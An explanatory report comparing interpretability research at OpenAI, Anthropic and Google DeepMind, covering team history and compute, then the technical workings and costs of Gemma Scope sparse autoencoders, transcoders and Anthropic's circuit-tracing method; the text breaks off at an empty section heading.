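Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI studied the neurons and circuits of vision models until he left to help found Anthropic. Some members stayed, including Nick Cammarata, who had started the team with him, and Gabriel Goh. In May 2023, Cammarata and Goh published an OpenAI paper with eight others that used GPT-4 to explain neurons in the older model GPT-2.

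In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had also co-written that paper. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Interpretability was one part of the plan, mostly as an automated way to search a model's internals for signs of trouble.

OpenAI promised Superalignment "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The share applied only to computing secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would fall to 2% of the total. It was unclear whether the team would get a fifth of the 2023 capacity throughout the four years or a fixed amount to use up over that period. The pledge covered all of Superalignment's research, and OpenAI did not say how much would go to interpretability.

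The team probably never received the promised share. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs and that its share of computing power had never come close to 20%. A few days earlier, after resigning, Leike had written publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. This supports the claim of a shortage, but he gave no figures, so the size of the shortfall rests on Fortune's sources.

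In June 2024 OpenAI published an interpretability study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which used a substantial amount of computing to find 16 million patterns in GPT-4.

By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May, and within days OpenAI dissolved Superalignment and moved its remaining members to other groups. Both men co-wrote the June paper with seven others, so most of the work was presumably done before they left. Even a major release can therefore be a poor guide to the current state of the team behind it or to the company's commitment.

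### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI's next major release in mechanistic interpretability came about 17 months later, in November 2025. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes small language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has few connections and researchers can follow what it does. Its authors are Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram, Jacob Coxon, Soham V. Govande, Bowen Baker and Dan Mossing. Gao had worked on both earlier papers and Mossing on the first.

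In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, posting as leogao (2025), wrote that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that OpenAI would probably never use the method directly to pretrain its leading models. He mainly hoped to understand one moderately capable model completely, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and to learn from it how such systems think in general. OpenAI called the approach "a very ambitious bet" and said that mechanistic interpretability had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning.

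Research like this needs a company willing to wait for results, and in early 2026 OpenAI was reportedly becoming less willing. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and several people said that those who did not work on language models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term research still took up most of OpenAI's computing and investment and included hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves.

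It's unclear which side of this divide interpretability fell on. The sparse-circuits group worked on language models, but small ones that would not improve ChatGPT. None of the employees' complaints in the article concerned interpretability, and Chen did not mention it in his reply.

OpenAI reorganised again in July 2026, merging its safety teams with research under Mia Glaese, according to *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) in the Mexican business magazine Expansión. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the Safety Systems group, left that month, and Saachi Jain became its interim head. Joshua Achiam, who had run teams working on safety and mission alignment, also announced he was leaving, after almost nine years.

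According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

Neither dispute shows what happened to the people who study models' internals. In late 2026 the sparse-circuits group's public record consisted of its November 2025 paper and the tools that followed in February. It did not clearly indicate the group's current size, manager or computing budget. The merger might have helped the group, since researchers who work more closely with model training can sometimes get computing and access to models more easily. It might also have exposed the group to the pressure for quick results that employees had described in February.

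### How the three companies compare

Anthropic is the only one of the three companies with a published headcount for its interpretability team, which had 18 people in June 2024. Counting the names that appear on both of two major papers from each company, published about a year and a half apart, gives a rough comparison of staff continuity. The bibliographies of the two Gemma Scope papers give the author lists for both Anthropic papers and OpenAI's earlier one, and OpenAI's announcement names the six authors on its later one.

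| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper | October 2023, 25 authors | July 2024, 10 authors | June 2024, 9 authors |
| Later paper | March 2025, 27 authors | December 2025, 6 authors | November 2025, 6 authors |
| Authors on both | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Half of Google DeepMind's earlier authors appear again, as do two-fifths of Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's nine. OpenAI's authorship was steadier before its Superalignment team ended, with six of the ten authors from May 2023 appearing again in June 2024. The larger change in its authors therefore seems to have come when that team ended or soon after.

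Inferring staffing from these author lists is partly guesswork. The two Gemma Scope papers cover the same kind of project, whereas OpenAI's move from SAEs to sparse models would have changed its author list even if nobody had left. Tom Dupré la Tour, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was still at OpenAI in June 2025, when he and Mossing published a study that used SAEs to investigate misbehaviour in models. Anthropic also credits people from across the company, which makes its lists longer and may lower the share of authors who appear again on later papers.

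Olah has led interpretability research at Anthropic since the company began. Google DeepMind's team has changed leads at least once, and Nanda has led it since about 2024. At OpenAI, Olah left, followed by the two heads of Superalignment, and the 2025 announcement lists authors but no team or lead.

People also move between the companies. Anthropic's March 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, lists a C. McDougall as an author, apparently the Callum McDougall who then led Gemma Scope 2. Wes Gurnee, the Anthropic paper's second author, had written an interpretability paper with Nanda in 2023. A departure can therefore hurt one company's team without the field losing the person's skills.

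### Distance from products

Google DeepMind's team has moved closest to the company's products. It formed an applied interpretability subteam, which Google DeepMind advertised as using models' internals to make them safer in production. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team had helped build probes into the company's defences against misuse by July 2026. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that cost matters a lot in such work, because a monitor that doubles the cost of running Gemini doubles the budget Google needs for it. Probes are cheap enough to use every time the model runs.

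Nanda does not think usefulness compromises safety research. He told Wiblin that work that can't make models better at doing what people want is often poor safety work, and that companies overlook many improvements nobody would object to. Busy decision-makers find it easier to say yes when a safety team has already written the code. On this view, working close to a product gives the team influence. It also affects which problems are worth the team's time.

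In their hiring post, Farquhar and Shah say that the wider safety team focuses more than its counterparts at Anthropic and OpenAI on AI systems much more capable than today's. They admit that this is only their perception of the other companies, and they were trying to attract applicants. They expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, so the difference may be shrinking.

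Anthropic's team falls somewhere in between, doing both basic research on Claude and safety audits with deadlines. OpenAI's sparse-circuits work was the furthest from a product, but a team can study something with no commercial use and still depend on executives for all its GPUs. None of the companies publishes an interpretability budget, so any ranking of the teams' financial independence would be speculation.

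### What they publish

The differences in what the companies publish matter more to outsiders. Anthropic publishes steadily on its own site, but much of that work is about Claude, whose weights outsiders cannot get. Google DeepMind's largest releases are for open-weight models, and many of its papers are by people it advised but did not employ. OpenAI's three main releases came in May 2023, June 2024 and November 2025, and each used a different method.

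Whether a team continues a line of work may affect how useful its releases remain. Google DeepMind could release a second Gemma Scope with relatively little effort because it still had the code and many of the people who had written it. OpenAI's 2025 models were a new line of research rather than a successor to its 2024 SAEs, so groups that had built on those SAEs had less to carry over. It's unclear whether OpenAI changed direction because people had left or because Gao and his colleagues thought they had a better idea.

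## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: trained dictionaries for open models

The two Gemma Scope releases consist mainly of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Google DeepMind trained. The 2024 release covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Anyone who uses these SAEs also accepts the team's decisions about which text to train on, how many latents to include and how many should fire at once.

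### Recording and storing activations

Lieberum and colleagues ran text through a Gemma 2 model and recorded activations at three sites in each layer: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer as each adds its results. Each SAE works on one site in one layer. They drew the text from the same mix as the training data of the earlier Gemma 1 models and discarded activations for padding and for the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

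They stored each number at 32-bit precision, which takes four bytes. According to the technical report *Gemma 2* (2024), the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the model with about nine billion parameters, is 3,584 numbers wide. For eight billion tokens, that makes:

8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes ≈ 104 tebibytes (TiB)

Lieberum and colleagues round this to 100 TiB for one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The same calculation for all three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models gives about 18 pebibytes (PiB), close to the team's figure of 17. The total reached about 20 PiB because some SAEs needed 16 billion tokens, others used the 27B model, and the team kept spare data.

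The team stored the language model's activations instead of running the model again for each SAE. It calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them once, and it also wanted to be able to retrain SAEs with different settings. A group with little disk space, or one that knew all its settings in advance, might do better to generate activations during training.

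Lieberum and colleagues then shuffled the activations, but only within groups of about a million, which is much less thorough than Anthropic's method. They guessed, without testing this, that a perfect shuffle would not have improved their results much. If they are right, a university group could skip some of the engineering that Anthropic found necessary.

Reading the data back was harder because an SAE has only two layers of weights, so each training step is short and the processors quickly run out of data. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. The team set up servers that each read part of the data for one site and layer and passed it to several training jobs, so SAEs with different settings could share one read. Jobs that fell behind could fetch the batches they had missed. As a result, the SAEs did not all see the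 same data in the same order, which the team accepted for speed.

### How the SAE works

Before training, the team divided the activations by a constant so that their average squared length was 1. Raw activations can be hundreds of times larger in one layer than in another, and rescaling them let the team use similar settings across layers. After training, the team built the constant into the SAE so users can feed in raw activations.

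An SAE takes an activation x of n numbers and computes a score for each of its M latents. M is much larger than n, and in Gemma Scope it ranges from about 16,000 to about a million. The encoder computes the scores:

z = Ex + b

Here E is a matrix of learned weights with M rows and n columns, b is a list of M learned offsets, and z is the list of scores. A threshold then decides which latents fire:

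fᵢ = zᵢ × H(zᵢ − θᵢ)

In this formula, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, zᵢ is its score, and θᵢ is its threshold, a positive number that the SAE learns. H equals 1 if the number in brackets is positive and 0 if it isn't. A latent whose score exceeds its threshold keeps that score, and every other latent is set to zero. This rule is the JumpReLU. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Df + c

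The dictionary D is a matrix with n rows and M columns, and each column is the direction of one latent. The list of strengths is f, the list of n learned offsets is c, and the reconstruction is x̂.

Earlier SAEs used a simpler rule, the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem with this rule. Suppose a latent for idioms scores 1.3 on an idiom and 0.2 on ordinary text. With a ReLU, it fires on both. Lowering its offset by 0.5 stops it from firing on the ordinary text, but also reduces the idiom's score to 0.8, so the SAE underestimates how strongly the idiom is present. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0 for the ordinary text and 1.3 for the idiom.

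Training adjusts E, b, θ, D and c to minimise a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term, the squared error, is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second term, ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents that fire, known as L0, and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty for each one. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE with a less accurate reconstruction. Many older SAEs instead penalised the total strength of the latents, known as L1, which weakened even latents that should have fired strongly.

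Counting latents makes the thresholds hard to train. Training makes small changes that reduce the loss, but a tiny change to a threshold usually switches no latent on or off, so the loss stays the same. The loss averaged over many activations does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this change from the scores very close to the threshold. If a latent that only just fires reduces the squared error by more than about λ, training lowers its threshold, and if it reduces the error by less, training raises the threshold. They had to choose how close a score must be to count, because a wide window biases the estimate and a narrow one contains so few scores that the estimate is noisy.

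OpenAI's SAEs from June 2024 used another rule, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores for every token. JumpReLU lets that number vary, and it takes less compute to train because it doesn't sort the scores. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same sparsity, and often slightly more accurately.

### The 2024 release

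Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer and site of the two smaller models, but for far fewer layers and sites of the 27B model and the chat version of the 9B model.

| Gemma 2 model | Latents per SAE, all layers and sites | Latents per SAE, residual stream of selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 | 33,000 to 1 million |
| 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 | 33,000 to 1 million |
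| 27B | none | 131,000 (three layers) |
| 9B, chat version | none | 16,000 and 131,000 (three layers) |

The main release has 431 SAEs, counting each combination of model, layer, site and dictionary size once, with about 34 million latents in total. Many of these latents probably overlap, since SAEs of different sizes or in neighbouring layers can learn the same concept. The team also trained several versions of each SAE with different values of λ, which brings the total to more than 2,000 SAEs. SAEs with 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

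For one layer in each of the two smaller models, the team made a series of SAEs in which the number of latents doubles at each step, from 16,000 to 524,000. This lets researchers study what happens to a latent as the dictionary grows. Many latents split into several more specialised ones, a problem the team returned to in Gemma Scope 2.

### How much computing it took

Lieberum and colleagues compared the compute they used with the training compute of two different models. In the technical paper, they said they had used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In the announcement, they gave the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B.

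GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train, according to the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². The same paper gives a rule for estimating the training compute of other models, which is to allow six operations per parameter per token. The Gemma 2 report gives the 9B model 9.24 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens:

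6 × 9.24 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ operations

Fifteen per cent of this is 6.7 × 10²² operations, or 6.0 × 10²² without the 0.9 billion parameters that turn tokens into vectors. Both descriptions therefore come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations. Gemma 2 9B also learned from the predictions of a larger model, and the percentage would be smaller if it counted the computing that produced them.

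Applying the rule of six to the SAEs themselves gives a third estimate. Training one SAE for each of the 431 combinations takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations, and training five versions of each takes about 6 × 10²². The released SAEs can therefore account for nearly all the computing the team reported. If they do, the reported figure probably leaves out most failed runs and earlier experiments, and the whole project used more computing than reported.

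The rule also helps explain why the team stored so much data. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so sending 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents on the resulting activations takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹, less than a third as many. Without stored activations, the team would have used far more compute rerunning Gemma than training SAEs.

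### What an outside group would pay

Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,000 latents could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that speed, training on eight billion tokens (about 1.95 million batches) takes about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, the whole release would take about 260,000 chip-hours. Neither Gemma Scope paper gives a cost in dollars.

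The cost depends on the provider and the contract. The table below assumes prices of $1 per chip-hour and one cent per gigabyte per month. These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not any provider's quoted rates, so a group that pays twice as much can double the result.

| | One SAE for Gemma 2 9B | All of Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 195 chip-hours | 260,000 chip-hours |
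| Cost at $1 per chip-hour | about $200 | about $260,000 |
| Storage | 115 terabytes | 22,500 terabytes |
| Monthly cost at one cent per gigabyte | about $1,150 | about $225,000 |

The estimate leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of running Gemma to collect the activations. It also assumes that every SAE trains as efficiently as the one Lieberum and colleagues timed. A group could avoid most of the storage cost by working on one site at a time and deleting the activations afterwards, but it would have to collect them again to retrain an SAE.

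Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey has access to four GPUs. If each did twice the work of a TPUv3 chip, the four could train one SAE in about a day but would need 3.7 years to train the whole release. Even an Anthropic fellow, with about $60,000 for computing over four months, could buy less than a quarter of the chip-hours needed at the assumed price.

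Many projects need much less data than Gemma Scope did. For *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), researchers trained their own SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B on about 50 million tokens, 80 times fewer than Google DeepMind used for its smallest SAEs. At four bytes per number, the activations would take about 460 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The researchers also evaluated Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer. Groups testing a new way of training SAEs can often train their own, at least on a small scale. Gemma Scope saves the most work for people who need SAEs with long training runs or SAEs for many layers.

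### How good the 2024 dictionaries are

Lieberum and colleagues used several metrics because "there is no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for the quality of an SAE or its latents.

To measure added loss, the team replaced a model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They also measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the SAE's average squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 1. The team plotted both measures against the average number of active latents, since an SAE can improve its reconstruction just by using more latents. The tests used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

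At the same sparsity, SAEs with more latents reconstructed activations more accurately. The fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three sites, but added loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. The team's explanation is that everything later layers receive passes through the residual stream, so even a small error there can raise the loss a lot. A single MLP contributes only a small part of that stream, so a fairly large error in its output may hardly matter.

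The SAEs' performance also varied with the type of text. Of the collections the team tested, the SAEs did best on mathematics problems, possibly because these follow set patterns. They did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. The dictionaries are therefore less reliable for studying how Gemma 2 handles other languages.

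Judged by added loss, SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself. The gap was larger in unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If they are right, a dictionary could score well on added loss and still miss some features that a researcher studying chatbots wants to find.

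To judge whether people could understand the latents, the team reported results from a study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. In one test, human raters examined randomly chosen latents. In another, a language model explained each latent and then used the explanation to predict where the latent would fire. Latents from JumpReLU, TopK and an older Google DeepMind design scored about the same on both tests. This suggests that JumpReLU's better reconstruction did not make its latents harder to understand, but it doesn't establish that the latents match concepts used by the model being studied.

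Some latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% did so, or at most 78. If 78 latents each fired on a tenth of all tokens, they would account for about eight of the active latents on an average token, or about a sixth of the total in an SAE that uses 50 at a time.

Users can save memory by running the SAEs at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit, which the team found made a negligible difference.

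### Transcoders

The single set of transcoders in the 2024 release, for Gemma 2 2B, uses the same kind of encoder, threshold and decoder as the SAEs. Here x is the input to an MLP, and the target is the MLP's output y:

ŷ = Df + c

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖², again with a penalty on the number of active latents. An SAE trained on y can identify the features in the MLP's output, while a transcoder also connects them to the input that produced them.

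In Gemma 2 2B, replacing MLPs with transcoders increased the model's loss more than inserting MLP SAEs of the same sparsity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the opposite in GPT-2 Small, a much older model. Lieberum and colleagues could not explain the difference. Transcoders might work less well on larger or more modern models, JumpReLU might improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders, other training details might differ, or one team might have had a bug in its code.

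### What changed in Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind described Gemma Scope 2 as the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, to its knowledge.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| SAEs for chat versions | Three layers of 9B | Every layer of all five models |
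| Transcoders | Gemma 2 2B | All five models |
| Dictionaries that span layers | None | Crosscoders for all five models, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Activations stored | About 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The team stored about five times as much data as before. At the assumed price of one cent per gigabyte per month, storing it for a month would cost $1.1 million. The technical paper doesn't give the number of tokens per SAE or the total compute, so the training cost can't be estimated in the same way.

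The team included the 27B model in full mainly because some behaviour appears only in larger models. It also wanted to let people study chatbot behaviour, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and cases where a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Google DeepMind needed better chat data for Gemma Scope 2 than it had used in 2024, when it put chat markers around ordinary documents instead of using real conversations. It took user prompts from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had the Gemma 3 models answer them, and continued training the base-model SAEs on the activations from these exchanges.

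The ordinary training text also changed, coming from the same mix as Gemma 3's own training data. Google had increased the amount of multilingual text in that mix, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). This should help with the weakness the Europarl test revealed, but the team did not report repeating the test.

Another change gave the team more control over sparsity. In 2024 it chose a value of λ and then found out how many latents fired. Gemma Scope 2 replaces the old penalty with one that aims for a target number, L*:

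λ × (2/L*) × (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

The penalty grows when too many or too few latents fire. The team added a second penalty for latents that fire very often, and found that a strong version could eliminate those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

### Matryoshka training

The sparsity penalty can encourage an SAE to learn the wrong concepts. Suppose a model represents "red" and "car" separately. An SAE with spare latents can reduce the penalty by adding a "red car" latent, so that one latent is active for a red car instead of two, but the new latent reveals nothing new about the model. Similarly, a punctuation latent in a small SAE might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one, which may then have no latent for punctuation in general.

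Matryoshka training is meant to prevent this. The SAE has to reconstruct each activation using only a small first group of latents, then using a larger group that contains the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The early latents therefore have to cover common, general concepts, while later ones can specialise. In a check on Gemma 3 1B, the team found that earlier latents fired more often, though not in strict order.

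Google DeepMind's announcement said that the Matryoshka technique helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope", without naming the flaws. The team is more cautious in the technical paper, where it still lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with the splitting of latents. The paper also does not compare SAEs trained with and without the technique.

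The team trained a few dictionaries for a short final stage in which the model's predictions had to stay close to the originals when reconstructed activations replaced the real ones. This rewards a dictionary for keeping the information that affects what the model writes, even if that information is only a small part of the activation.

### Skip connections and dictionaries that span layers

MLPs transform their input in complicated ways, but some of what they do may be close to linear, which means that a single matrix can reproduce it. An ordinary transcoder uses up latents on this part. Gemma Scope 2 therefore has transcoders with and without a skip connection, which adds a direct path from the input to the output:

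ŷ = Df + c + Sx

The skip connection uses a learned matrix, S, to handle the linear part of the computation, and the latents represent the rest. The team found that this left less variance unexplained at a given sparsity. Part of the improvement comes from having more parameters, and S does not separate its contribution into concepts that someone could label.

A separate dictionary for each layer can also miss features that a model spreads over several layers. To find these, the team trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that work on more than one layer. Each latent reads from one of four selected layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones among the four. It cannot help reconstruct earlier layers, because a later layer cannot influence an earlier one.

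Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) apply the same idea to the MLPs in every layer, and researchers can use them to draw attribution graphs. They take a lot of compute because each layer needs a separate set of decoder weights for itself and every later layer. That makes 210 sets for a 20-layer model and 1,830 for a 60-layer model. The team released CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models.

The team adapted code for sparse calculations by Leo Gao of OpenAI to limit the arithmetic, so OpenAI's interpretability work helped a competitor. The team also started training the multi-layer dictionaries from latents in the finished single-layer ones, leaving out those that seemed to repeat a latent already chosen from an earlier layer. In one crosscoder, the directions were still fairly close to their starting values at the end of training. Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that the single-layer latents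 were a good approximation, but the starting point may also have kept the crosscoder from finding a different solution.

### How the team tested Gemma Scope 2

The team again measured added loss and variance unexplained, and again found that errors in the residual stream did the most damage. It also repeated its warning that there was still no agreed measure of dictionary quality, in almost the same words it had used in 2024, roughly 17 months earlier.

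This time the team used a language model instead of human raters. They showed it some passages on which a latent fired and some on which it did not, and asked it to explain when the latent fired. They then gave the model that explanation with a shuffled list of passages, and scored the latent by how well the model picked out those on which it fired. On Gemma 3 1B, latents that fired more frequently scored slightly worse. Using more latents at once, or a larger dictionary, improved reconstruction without much effect on these scores.

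A label can pass this test and still be too broad or too narrow, because the passages are only a sample of what the latent responds to. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), by outside researchers, used Gemma Scope 2 to audit automatic labels across languages, scripts and rewordings.

The team also compared CLTs with ordinary transcoders on Gemma 3 1B. The CLTs generally produced simpler graphs, in which fewer latents accounted for the same share of the influence on the model's answer. In the paper's example, the model has to complete "The National Data Authority (N" with the right abbreviation. Skip connections simplified the graphs further for both kinds of transcoder.

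### Choosing and reusing a dictionary

Gemma Scope 2 contains so many versions that users need advice on which to download. In the model card for the 4B chat model, Google DeepMind generally recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 fire at a time. These are available for four layers, between 25% and 85% of the way through the model. The SAEs that cover every layer come in only two sizes, 16,000 and 256,000 latents, with a target of either 10 or 100 firing at a time.

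Google DeepMind's recommended SAEs would have limited the audit of automatic labels to four layers of Gemma 3 27B. To cover every layer, the audit used smaller, sparser SAEs with 16,384 latents, 10 to 20 of them active at a time. It then checked that its findings held for other sizes and sparsity levels, and for SAEs that another group had made for Llama 3.1 8B.

Both releases have a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the dictionaries as long as they credit the source. The dictionaries are of little use without the Gemma models, which Google licenses under its own terms. The terms for comparable tools vary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 that have standard open-source licences, and CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B that were used with their author's permission.

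## Released tools for tracing circuits: Anthropic's circuit-tracer and OpenAI's sparse models

A transcoder identifies the latents active in one MLP, but a model's answer usually depends on many MLPs. Anthropic's circuit-tracer library works on existing models and links latents from different layers into a graph. OpenAI instead trained small models with so few connections that researchers can follow them directly.

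### Replacing the MLPs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., March 2025) described Anthropic's circuit-tracing method and tested it on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), published the same day, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

MLPs are a large obstacle to tracing influence through a model. An MLP's response to two inputs together is usually not the sum of its responses to each one, so there is no simple way to divide the credit for its output between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore put a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in place of the MLPs. At each layer l, the CLT computes how strongly its latents fire:

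f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

Here x(l) is the residual stream at that layer, E(l) is a matrix of learned weights, and f(l) is the list of strengths. The CLT then estimates the output of the layer's MLP from the latents of that layer and every earlier one:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l)

Each D is a separate dictionary. D(2→5), for example, turns the latents of layer 2 into their contribution at layer 5. If a model adds the same information at several layers, ordinary transcoders may need a separate latent for each layer, while a CLT can use one latent for all of them, which makes the graph simpler.

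Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each latent:

λ × tanh(c × ‖d‖ × f)

In the penalty, f is the latent's strength, ‖d‖ is the combined length of the directions it writes, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a latent that fires very strongly is penalized little more than one that fires fairly strongly. The penalty therefore mainly discourages the use of many latents at once in the CLT.

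Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original.

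### Building the graph

To correct for the CLT's errors, Ameisen and colleagues make a separate copy of the model for each prompt. They run the original model, compare each MLP's real output with the CLT's estimate, and add the difference back as an error term. They also keep the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

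With these parts fixed, a latent's score before its threshold is a simple sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier latents and error terms. The contribution of an earlier latent s to a later latent t is:

A = f × w

Here f is the strength of s and w is the weight of the connection on this prompt. The weight combines every route from s to t that does not pass through another latent:

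w = Σ d(l)ᵀ J(l) e

The sum runs over the layers l that s writes to before t reads. s writes the direction d(l) at layer l, and t reads the direction e. The matrix J(l) describes how a change at layer l travels through the fixed attention patterns and the residual stream to where t reads it.

In an invented example, a "Texas" latent fires at 5 and its connection to a "say Austin" latent has a weight of 0.4, so it adds 2 to that latent's score. A "capital" latent adds 1.5 and an error term subtracts 0.5, which brings the score to 3. The "say Austin" latent fires if its threshold is below 3.

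One backward pass, the kind of calculation used in training, computes exactly how much everything earlier in the model contributes to one chosen latent. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), some earlier researchers had to turn off active latents one at a time, rerunning the model for each, which took a lot of computation even for small models.

The full graph is too large to read. About a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the parts of the graph with little direct or indirect influence on the answer. Their default settings remove about nine in ten nodes (the latents, tokens, error terms and outputs in the graph) and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. That can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a researcher has to label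 the important latents and group similar ones by hand.

The graph is only a hypothesis, because the copy can give the right answer through a different mechanism than the original model's. Researchers test it by changing a latent's value in the original model and checking whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

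### The Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 2.5 million latents that they had trained themselves.

After computing and pruning the graph, the researchers labelled its latents and found a group for "Texas", like the one found in Claude. In the version of the graph they saved on Neuronpedia, this group has six latents, all active at the word "Dallas". The model therefore seems to retrieve the state as soon as it reads the city's name, before it reaches the end of the question.

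They then made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a "California" group. To test whether these groups determined the answer, they returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to 10 times their original strength. They limited the change to layers 16 to 21 of the model's 26. The probabilities Hanna and colleagues report are for a slightly different wording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in":

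| Next token | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | below 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

Sacramento became the most likely answer, which is good evidence that later layers look up the capital of whichever state's latents are active. If the California latents had only made the model write about California, a larger city would have been at least as natural an answer. "San", which begins the names of several larger cities, also became more likely, but it remained much less likely than Sacramento.

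Multiplying latents by −4 and 10 pushes them far outside their usual range, so the experiment shows what these latents can do, but not how much they contributed to the original answer. Researchers studying the same kind of prompt in the same model also found shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently uses both routes.

### What the graphs leave out

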